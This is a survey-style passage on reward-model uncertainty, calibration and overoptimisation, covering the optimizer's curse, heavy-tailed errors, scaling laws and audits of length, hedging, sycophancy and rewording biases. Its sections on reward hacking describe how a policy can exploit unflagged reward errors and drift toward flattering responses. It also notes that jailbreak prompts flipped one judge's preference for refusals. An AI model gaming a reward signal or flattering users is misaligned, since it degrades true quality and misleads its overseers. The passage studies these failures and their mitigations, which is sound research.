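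*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble correlated only weakly with their errors, although their average prediction was well calibrated. Choosing new pairs for labelling by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. The models all started from one language model and differed in the random weights of their last layer, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared starting point made them too similar. The members of *RewardUQ*'s ensembles also share a starting point, though its adapters leave them more room to diverge.

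### Calibration figures

Benchmarks list the preferred response first, which complicates measuring a reward model's calibration. If a developer sorts the pairs by the predicted probability that the first response wins and compares that with how often it does win, the observed rate will be 100% whatever the model predicted. *RewardUQ* therefore enters every pair twice, once in each order.

On this measure, all its methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10 on *RewardBench*. It had chosen the training settings so that the ECE was below 0.05 on held-out pairs from one of the training collections. It also measured how far the observed frequency of preference fell outside the ranges, and this error stayed below 0.04. This error is easier to keep low than the ECE, because a method that gave every response an enormous range would have an error of zero.

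A model with an ECE of just under 0.10 can still make many confident errors. If its average confidence is 0.95 and it is right 86% of the time, it makes 140 errors in 1,000 comparisons, rather than the 50 its confidence implies. *RewardBench* may also be a poor test of performance on unseen comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves it out of one of its averages because of known contamination, meaning that some test material has ended up in training data.

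Peng and colleagues report a lower figure for their own model, an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.088 for ArmoRM, an established reward model. They used half of another benchmark, RM-Bench, at its normal difficulty, to fit a formula that turns margins into probabilities, and measured calibration on the other half. Because both halves came from the same benchmark, the test measures calibration on familiar kinds of pair, and the result could differ for new kinds.

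They also discarded every comparison with a margin below 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of the pairs that remained, which were about half of the total. Its two sizes were right on 77.0% and 78.4% of all the pairs, so the half it was most confident about must still have contained between 28% and 30% of its errors. Chance would have put half of the errors there, so the model's confidence does rank errors better than chance.

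Accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench gives another view of misplaced confidence. It tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as style and length. These are some of the scores that Peng and colleagues report, in percentages:

| Reward model | *RewardBench* | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
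| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 78.4 | 69.7 |

A model's confidence in a two-way comparison can't be lower than 50%, because the model picks whichever response has the higher probability. The first model is right on only 42.1% of the hard pairs, so its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 7.9 percentage points. Its ECE on those pairs is therefore at least 0.079, and sizeable margins would raise it further. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because no positive temperature can move a probability from above 50% to below it.

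Random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 42.1% suggests that the model relies on a shortcut that favors the wrong response on these pairs. The first four of these models date from 2024, and newer reward models may do better. The table also shows that a model can score high on one benchmark and still have this problem. The model that scored 86.0% on *RewardBench* was the best of the five on the hard pairs.

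### Errors that come from the labels

Peng and colleagues found another weakness, which more varied ensembles would not have fixed. When a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains, and an automatic labeller treats the complaint as evidence of a bad response. The researchers used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

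They then trained the smaller version of their model without those corrections, which covered a very small number of labels, and it mostly stopped favouring refusals. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where the right response to a sensitive request was a refusal, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where the request was harmless and the right response was to help.

By the same arithmetic as before, the uncorrected model was overconfident by at least 21.5 percentage points on the sensitive requests. Members of an ensemble trained on the same labels would all learn from the same complaints, so they might well still disagree little. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* might do no better, because its matrix $H$ depends on the features of the training pairs and would be the same if all the labels were reversed. Both methods estimate the effect of having too few labels, but here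 the labels were wrong.

### The confidence of language models used as judges

Developers can also ask a language model which of two responses is better, without using a scoring layer. A model used this way is called a *judge*, and it usually writes out its reasons before its verdict. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* reports that strong judges handle unfamiliar inputs much better than ordinary reward models do, even without extra training, but cost far more to run.

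A judge has no reward margin, so a developer has to measure its confidence another way. The developer can read the probability of the verdict's token, ask for several verdicts and see how often they agree, or have the judge state its confidence in words. In *Safety-Flag*'s tests of language models that moderate content, the token probability ranked errors best, which is some reason to prefer it for judges as well.

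Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to make language models overstate their confidence when they express it in words. They traced this partly to the reward models, which gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, whatever their quality. Most judges are chatbots trained this way, so they may also overstate their confidence in their verdicts on other models' answers. This is an inference, since the finding concerns answers to questions, but a verdict is itself an answer to a question.

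Some reward models check mathematical solutions one step at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-Wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* proposes CoT Entropy as a measure of such a model's uncertainty about each step, and reports that it works better than existing measures. Mathematics is a favourable case because a step is either valid or invalid, whereas a reward model for poems also has to account for disagreement among raters.

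*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a fast reward model for the comparisons it is confident about and an LLM judge for the rest. This is the reject option with a language model in place of the doctor, and it misses confident errors for the same reason. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their model. If a perfect judge took over the less confident half of the comparisons on RM-Bench, the overall error rate would fall from about 22% to 6.5%, and all the remaining errors would be in the more confident half.

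## Why optimising a score selects errors that uncertainty does not flag

The confident errors that a judge never sees are a small share of the comparisons on a fixed benchmark. Their share grows when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring responses, because an error that raises a response's score also makes the developer more likely to keep it. To see how much it grows, write the score of a response $y$ as

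$$r(y) = v(y) + \varepsilon(y),$$

where $v$ is the true reward, meaning the quality that the score should measure, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54. If a reward model's errors follow the same distribution, a developer who samples ten equally good responses and keeps the highest-scoring one gains nothing, although its score is on average 1.54 too high.

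The general proof takes two lines, as Ben-Haim (2019) sets it out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $\hat{y}$ be the response with the highest score and $y^*$ the one with the highest true reward. Then

$$r(\hat{y}) - v(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; r(\hat{y}) - v(y^*) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - v(y^*).$$

The first step holds because $v(y^*)$ is at least $v(\hat{y})$, and the second because $r(\hat{y})$ is at least $r(y^*)$. The last expression is the error on one fixed response. If the scores are unbiased, this error averages zero, so the average error on the chosen response is zero or more.

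The curse is weaker when the options differ in value, because the best one often gets the highest estimate. With options worth −1, 0 and 1, this happens 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.) Errors that the options share also do less harm. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by 3 points, the same response still scores highest.

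Filtering out apparent failures can make the winner's curse worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change seems to help. Suppose a change lowers quality by 1 and the measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overestimates its effect by 1.53 on average.

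### Gaussian errors

How much of a high score is error depends on the distributions of $v$ and $\varepsilon$. The easiest case is when both are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of each other. If their variances are $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then among responses with score $s$

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid r = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

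The error makes up the same fraction of the score as it does of the total variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the equivalent formula for the true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Take a true reward with a standard deviation of 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error then makes up a fifth of the variance, and best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

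| Responses drawn | Score of the winner | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |

The gains slow down because the expected maximum of $n$ standard Gaussian draws is only about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ for large $n$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. But the true reward keeps rising in this model, so a developer who optimises harder still gets better responses, even though their true reward falls further short of the score.

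Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Here that means multiplying every score by 0.8, which removes the average disappointment without changing the winner. If the uncertainty $u$ differs between responses, the corrected score is

$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + u^2},$$

so uncertain responses lose more and the winner can change. The correction is only as good as the values of $u$.

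### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a Gaussian one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, selecting for very high scores can increase almost nothing but the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

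Their result for selection above a threshold $t$ requires the true reward and the error to be independent, and the true reward to have a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them alone is nearly always responsible. Finally, the true reward must have a much thinner tail than the error, in the sense that for some $p > 1$

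$$\frac{t^p \Pr(v > t)}{\Pr(\varepsilon > t)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Under these conditions, $\mathbb{E}[v \mid r \ge t]$ tends to $\mathbb{E}[v]$ as $t$ grows, so responses with extremely high scores are, on average, no better than responses picked at random.

Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus an independent error. The true reward is a standard Gaussian, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative and is larger in size than $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ of at least 1. The average true reward is then about 0.84 among responses that score at least 3, 0.21 among those that score at least 10, and 0.02 among those that score at least 100. About one response in 200 scores 10 or more, but a true reward of 10 or more has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so nearly all of these scores are due to the error. If the error were also a standard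 Gaussian, responses that score at least 10 would have an average true reward of about 5.1.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a common safeguard can fail. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training objective, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

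The *KL divergence* is zero if training leaves the policy unchanged, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the scores of $\pi_0$'s responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive limit on the divergence, however small, some policy scores above the target and stays within the limit.

In the heavy-tailed example, errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in two million. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by about 20. Its divergence is only 0.09, less than half that of best-of-2. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gets the same gain in score with a divergence of 0.00016. In both cases at least 99% of the responses come from the original distribution, so average quality hardly changes. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think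 ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence.

Actual reward models may not have heavy-tailed scores. A model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they could still follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide range. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly Gaussian for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger model on text from a chatbot, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. These are small, older models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

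A thin-tailed error doesn't make selection safe by itself. If the true reward has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has a thin enough tail, selecting for higher scores raises the average true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and they give a counterexample in which the true reward is again a standard Gaussian. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all the others exactly.

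At every level of true reward, this error averages zero. But an error of 8 has a probability of about 1 in 30,000, while a true reward of 8 has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{15}$. So almost every response that scores above 8 is a mediocre one with a large error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward tends to 1, because the highest scores favour the best of the mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0, but their conclusion still holds, since no amount of selection raises the average above 1. The example resembles a blind spot, in which large errors occur only on a kind of response that isn't especially good.

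### Adding an uncertainty penalty

If large errors came with high uncertainty, a developer could subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the uncertainty $u$ from each score. The penalised score is

$$r(y) - \lambda u(y) = v(y) + \bigl[\varepsilon(y) - \lambda u(y)\bigr].$$

This has the same form as before, with a new error term in brackets. Choosing the highest penalised score therefore selects for errors that are large relative to their uncertainty. Consider three hypothetical responses with $\lambda = 2$:

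| Response | True reward | Score | Uncertainty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Flagged error | 0 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Unflagged error | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The penalty moves the flagged error from first place to last, which leaves the unflagged error first. A larger $\lambda$ wouldn't help, because the good response and the unflagged error have the same uncertainty, so the penalty lowers their scores equally. Smith and Winkler's correction fails in the same way. If $\sigma_v = 1$, the corrected scores are 1.92 for the good response, 0.5 for the flagged error and 3.85 for the unflagged error.

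An unflagged error does no harm unless the search finds it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n returns only responses that the original policy produced, so the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability under that policy and the number of draws. If one response in 1,000 is such an error, the chance of drawing at least one, $1 - 0.999^n$, is 1% for 10 draws, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

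Reinforcement learning can also make a rare response common. The policy that maximises Liu and colleagues' objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its score, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 are like the good one and the remaining one is the unflagged error. With penalised scores, the error's share rises to 0.7% at $\tau = 1$, 5% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 75% at $\tau = 0.25$. Responses that score well also have large margins over a fixed reference, so the developer would get no warning of this from either the score or the penalty.

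### When a penalty is safe

The penalty is safe if no error exceeds it at any response that the policy can reach:

$$\varepsilon(y) \le \lambda u(y) \quad \text{for every reachable } y.$$

Every penalised score is then at most the true reward, so for the winner $\hat{y}$ and any other reachable response $y$

$$v(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; r(\hat{y}) - \lambda u(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; r(y) - \lambda u(y).$$

If no response's error exceeds its penalty, the winner's true reward is at least the highest penalised score. In the example, the flagged error meets this condition because its error is 5 and its penalty is 6. If the choice were only between the good response and the flagged error, the developer could be sure that the winner's true reward was at least 1.6. The unflagged error breaks the condition because its error is 4 and its penalty is only 0.4.

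Average calibration doesn't ensure this. If the condition fails for one response in 1,000, the reward model's ranges can still be right 99.9% of the time, and the model would pass almost any calibration test. Best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as common as under the original policy, so the bound from the discussion of failed searches applies with $W = n$. The failure rate can rise from 0.1% among random responses to at most 10% among the winners of best-of-100. In the example, the rate among winners is 9.5%, close to that limit.

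Even perfectly Gaussian errors with correctly estimated standard deviations occasionally break the condition. About 2.3% of them exceed twice their standard deviation. For a 95% chance that none of 1,000 independent errors exceeds its penalty, $\lambda$ would need to be about 3.9. These violations are usually small, though. An error of 4 with an uncertainty of 0.2 is 20 standard deviations, and a $\lambda$ large enough to cover it would also make the penalty on ordinary responses very large.

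*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a similar warning about choosing treatments. It constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts outcomes with an arbitrarily small average error on data from treatments chosen at random between 0 and 1. The model's prediction is highest for the treatment at 1, where the real outcome is zero, so none of the predicted benefit is real. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated on the historical data. It fails because choosing the treatment with the highest predicted outcome selects a point that has little weight in those data.

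### Where the argument can fail

The algebra does not guarantee that a reward model has unflagged errors that the policy can reach. If every large error came with high uncertainty, the safety condition would hold and the penalty would work. Classifiers do make errors that an ensemble doesn't flag, and reward models trained on the same wrong labels could well make the same errors as one another, but how often this happens among a policy's responses has to be measured.

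Theory suggests that some exploitable error will nearly always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who call two reward functions, such as a true one and a learned one, hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a developer can adjust the policy freely by small amounts, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. If the developer can only choose from a finite list of policies, and the list meets a mild technical condition, some imperfect reward functions are safe. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find a misranked policy or whether an uncertainty signal would flag it.

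Unflagged errors are also harmless if good responses outscore them. Suppose the true rewards are standard Gaussian, and the reward model scores ordinary responses exactly but gives each an uncertainty of 0.2. The best of 1,000 ordinary responses then has an average penalised score of 2.84, so the unflagged error at 3.6 usually beats it. With a million responses, the best ordinary one averages 4.46 and usually wins, unless the larger search also finds errors with higher scores. The outcome depends on whether very good responses or very large unflagged errors are more common among the highest scores. If the task is a sum with one right answer, the true reward has a maximum, and any score above it must be an error.

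Finally, the errors may be too rare to reach. If an unflagged error has a probability of one in a billion, best-of-1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing it. Rarity protects reinforcement learning less. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the last. If slightly flattering responses score a little higher, training makes them more common. More flattering responses then become more likely, and training can reach one that the original policy would almost never have written.

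### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far the true reward falls behind the score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

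The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With hypothetical values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws because the divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked it with up to 60,000 draws, which makes the fit more convincing.

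Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

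The gold score falls, so independent Gaussian error can't be the full explanation, because in that model more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, which is compatible with this explanation, or that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails. The curves compare two scores without any measure of uncertainty, so they don't show whether the errors were flagged.

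*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$. If a fraction $q$ of all responses suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

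$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}.$$

The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model the data contain no information about any others. If $q = 0.5$, increasing $M$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises this limit by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The mathematical model explains why gains level off but not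 why they reverse, because its proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, which is Smith and Winkler's correction. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

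## Which reward-model errors searches and policies have found

An overoptimisation curve shows that true reward fell while the score rose, but not which responses caused the fall. Researchers have looked for such responses by testing reward models for known biases, rewording their inputs, scoring every possible one-word answer and running searches for failures, and they have found many errors. Most of these studies recorded scores and rankings without a separate measure of uncertainty, so they show that reward models score bad responses highly, but not whether a measure of uncertainty would have flagged them.

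### Length, hedging and answer position

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and included the leader on RewardBench 2, a successor to *RewardBench*. The fifth was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa.

One test for length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers each. One answer was correct and about 171 words long, one was incorrect and about 184 words, and one was a longer version of the correct answer, at about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. For all five models, the rate differed significantly between the two lengths. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct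 answer when it was much longer. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the lower scores for long answers may be deserved, though, if the language model that lengthened them also introduced mistakes.

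The second test added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. A reward model that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

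Moving the correct option between positions A and D in a multiple-choice question also changed every model's results significantly, by 2% to 28%.

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score stated confidence. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, recorded which label earned the highest score, and checked whether each model favoured higher labels on questions it could answer. The best rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would be perfect, and the DeBERTa model's was close to zero. They did not measure in these tests whether the models' own wrong scores came with small margins or high uncertainty.

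Uncertainty on such errors may be low. Length and assertiveness vary in almost any collection of responses, so a Bayesian linear head would probably assign low uncertainty to their effect, even if raters had rewarded them for the wrong reasons.

### Removing a bias from the features

Fein and colleagues repaired these biases without retraining the reward models. Let $h$ be the features from which the final layer computes the score. They averaged $h$ over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every response:

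$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. If the final layer computes the score as $w^\top h$, the correction changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. Suppose a hedged answer has a component of 3 along $p$, a plain one has 0, and $w^\top p = -1$. Hedging then lowers the score by 3 points through this direction, and the correction with $\alpha = 1$ adds them back.

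The method substantially reduced the length and hedging biases in all five models, and the position bias in three. After the hedging correction, each model scored direct wording higher where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The features therefore seem to contain some information about which answers the model is likely to misjudge, and the general bias against hedging had hidden it.

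The best amount to remove depends on the model. For one Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, removing the directions for the confidence labels raised the correlation between preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much lowered it to 0.01. The AllenAI model did best with half as much removed.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% before the repairs to 69.3% with all of them combined. The researchers' test for lost accuracy allowed a drop of up to five points, which is lenient because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

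The correlation between length and score is also a poor measure of length bias by itself. On RewardBench 2, the repair lowered it from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for a Skywork model that had been penalising long answers. In both cases, the repair moved the score in the intended direction.

### Agreement with the user and familiar style

Two biases resisted this repair. The first is agreement with the user, often called sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, in the sense that it gave the right option the highest score. They then added the user's own suggested answer to the question and measured how often the model favoured that answer:

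| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, a model would accept 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones. The AllenAI model accepted almost every right suggestion, but also most of the wrong ones. The DeBERTa model abandoned a correct answer about 40% of the time when the user suggested that same answer, so some of its changes probably come from unstable scores rather than deference.

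Whenever removing a single direction lowered agreement with wrong suggestions, it also made the model worse in some other way, such as by lowering agreement with right ones. The researchers conclude that the features for agreement overlap with features the model needs. This is plausible, because a good response agrees with the user when the user is right.

The other resistant bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. For a language model $m$, let $s_m(y \mid x)$ be the log-probability it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by the length of $y$ in bytes. The study compared this with the median for nine other language models:

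$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{j \neq m}\, s_j(y \mid x)$$

A high value means the text is more typical of $m$ than of the others. Across 4,800 responses, the average absolute correlation between this value and the reward was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. These correlations are not error rates, because part of the correlation reflects quality if text typical of a strong language model is also better on average.

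Neither test included an uncertainty signal. Because of how the user-agreement questions were selected, though, every error in the table's first column is a case where the same reward model's verdict differed with and without the suggestion. A developer who scored both versions could therefore flag all of these errors, but would have to know to remove the suggestion.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

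A reward model should rank two responses the same way when their wording changes but their meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the pairs in *RewardBench* and tested ten of that benchmark's leading models, including seven scoring models and three language models trained to judge which response is better. Most changes applied equally to both responses, so even a change that made the writing worse should not have altered their order. The researchers designed some changes to mislead, but didn't tailor them to any reward model.

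These are the accuracies before and after six of the changes, in percentages:

| Change | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
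| Misleading comments in program code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| Unused code from the other response | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

In the mathematics portion of *RewardBench*, every correct solution presents its final answer in one format and every incorrect solution uses another, so a reward model can earn a high score partly by recognising the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, three of the four models in the table lost 14 to 22 points, and InternLM2 lost nothing. Those three still ranked most pairs correctly, so they can't have relied on format alone.

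Prompts written to get chatbots to answer dangerous requests also affected some reward models much more than others. With one such prompt, Self-taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge, went from preferring the proper refusal 91% of the time to 8%, while the Skywork judge of the same size went from 92% to 89%. A few changes raised accuracy. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes.

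The study did not measure uncertainty on the pairs the models got wrong. One of the ten models, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, comes from the URM family, which predicts a distribution for the quality of a response, but the test used only its scores. This model's accuracy fell from 86% to 13% when unused code from the other response was added.

The accuracies still give a lower limit on overconfidence, by the same arithmetic as for the hard pairs in RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was 15% accurate on those pairs, so it was overconfident by at least 35 percentage points. This limit would hold even if all its margins were small, so it doesn't show how many errors would pass a threshold of 0.9.

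As with user agreement, comparing versions could signal uncertainty. If a reward model prefers one response but switches to the other when both are paraphrased, at least one of those preferences is wrong, and a developer could have a person check the pair. This method would miss errors that persist across paraphrases, such as a preference for assertive answers, unless the paraphrase also changed the tone.

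The researchers instead used paraphrases in training. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, their reward model $r$ minimises

$$\bigl(r(x, y) - s\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\bigr)^2$$

on average over the training data. The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises different scores for the same meaning. They set $\alpha$ to 10. The following table compares the result with ordinary training, with accuracy on the original pairs before the arrow and accuracy on the changed pairs after it:

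| Section of *RewardBench* | Ordinary training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop shrank in every section, and the gain extended to changes the model had never seen in training. But the drop shrank partly because the new model was less accurate on the original pairs. In the safety section, it did worse than the old model on both the original and the changed pairs.

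### Scoring every one-word answer

Audits like these depend on researchers guessing which features might mislead a reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this guesswork by testing every possible one-token answer to a single question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ten reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as the response, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

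The results differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to code fragments. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalise these words because they appear often in the unsafe responses that raters reject.

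Common words also tended to score higher. The effect was significant in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, and in five after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. They suggest that part of the effect comes from the language models underlying the reward models, which learned to assign high probability to common words.

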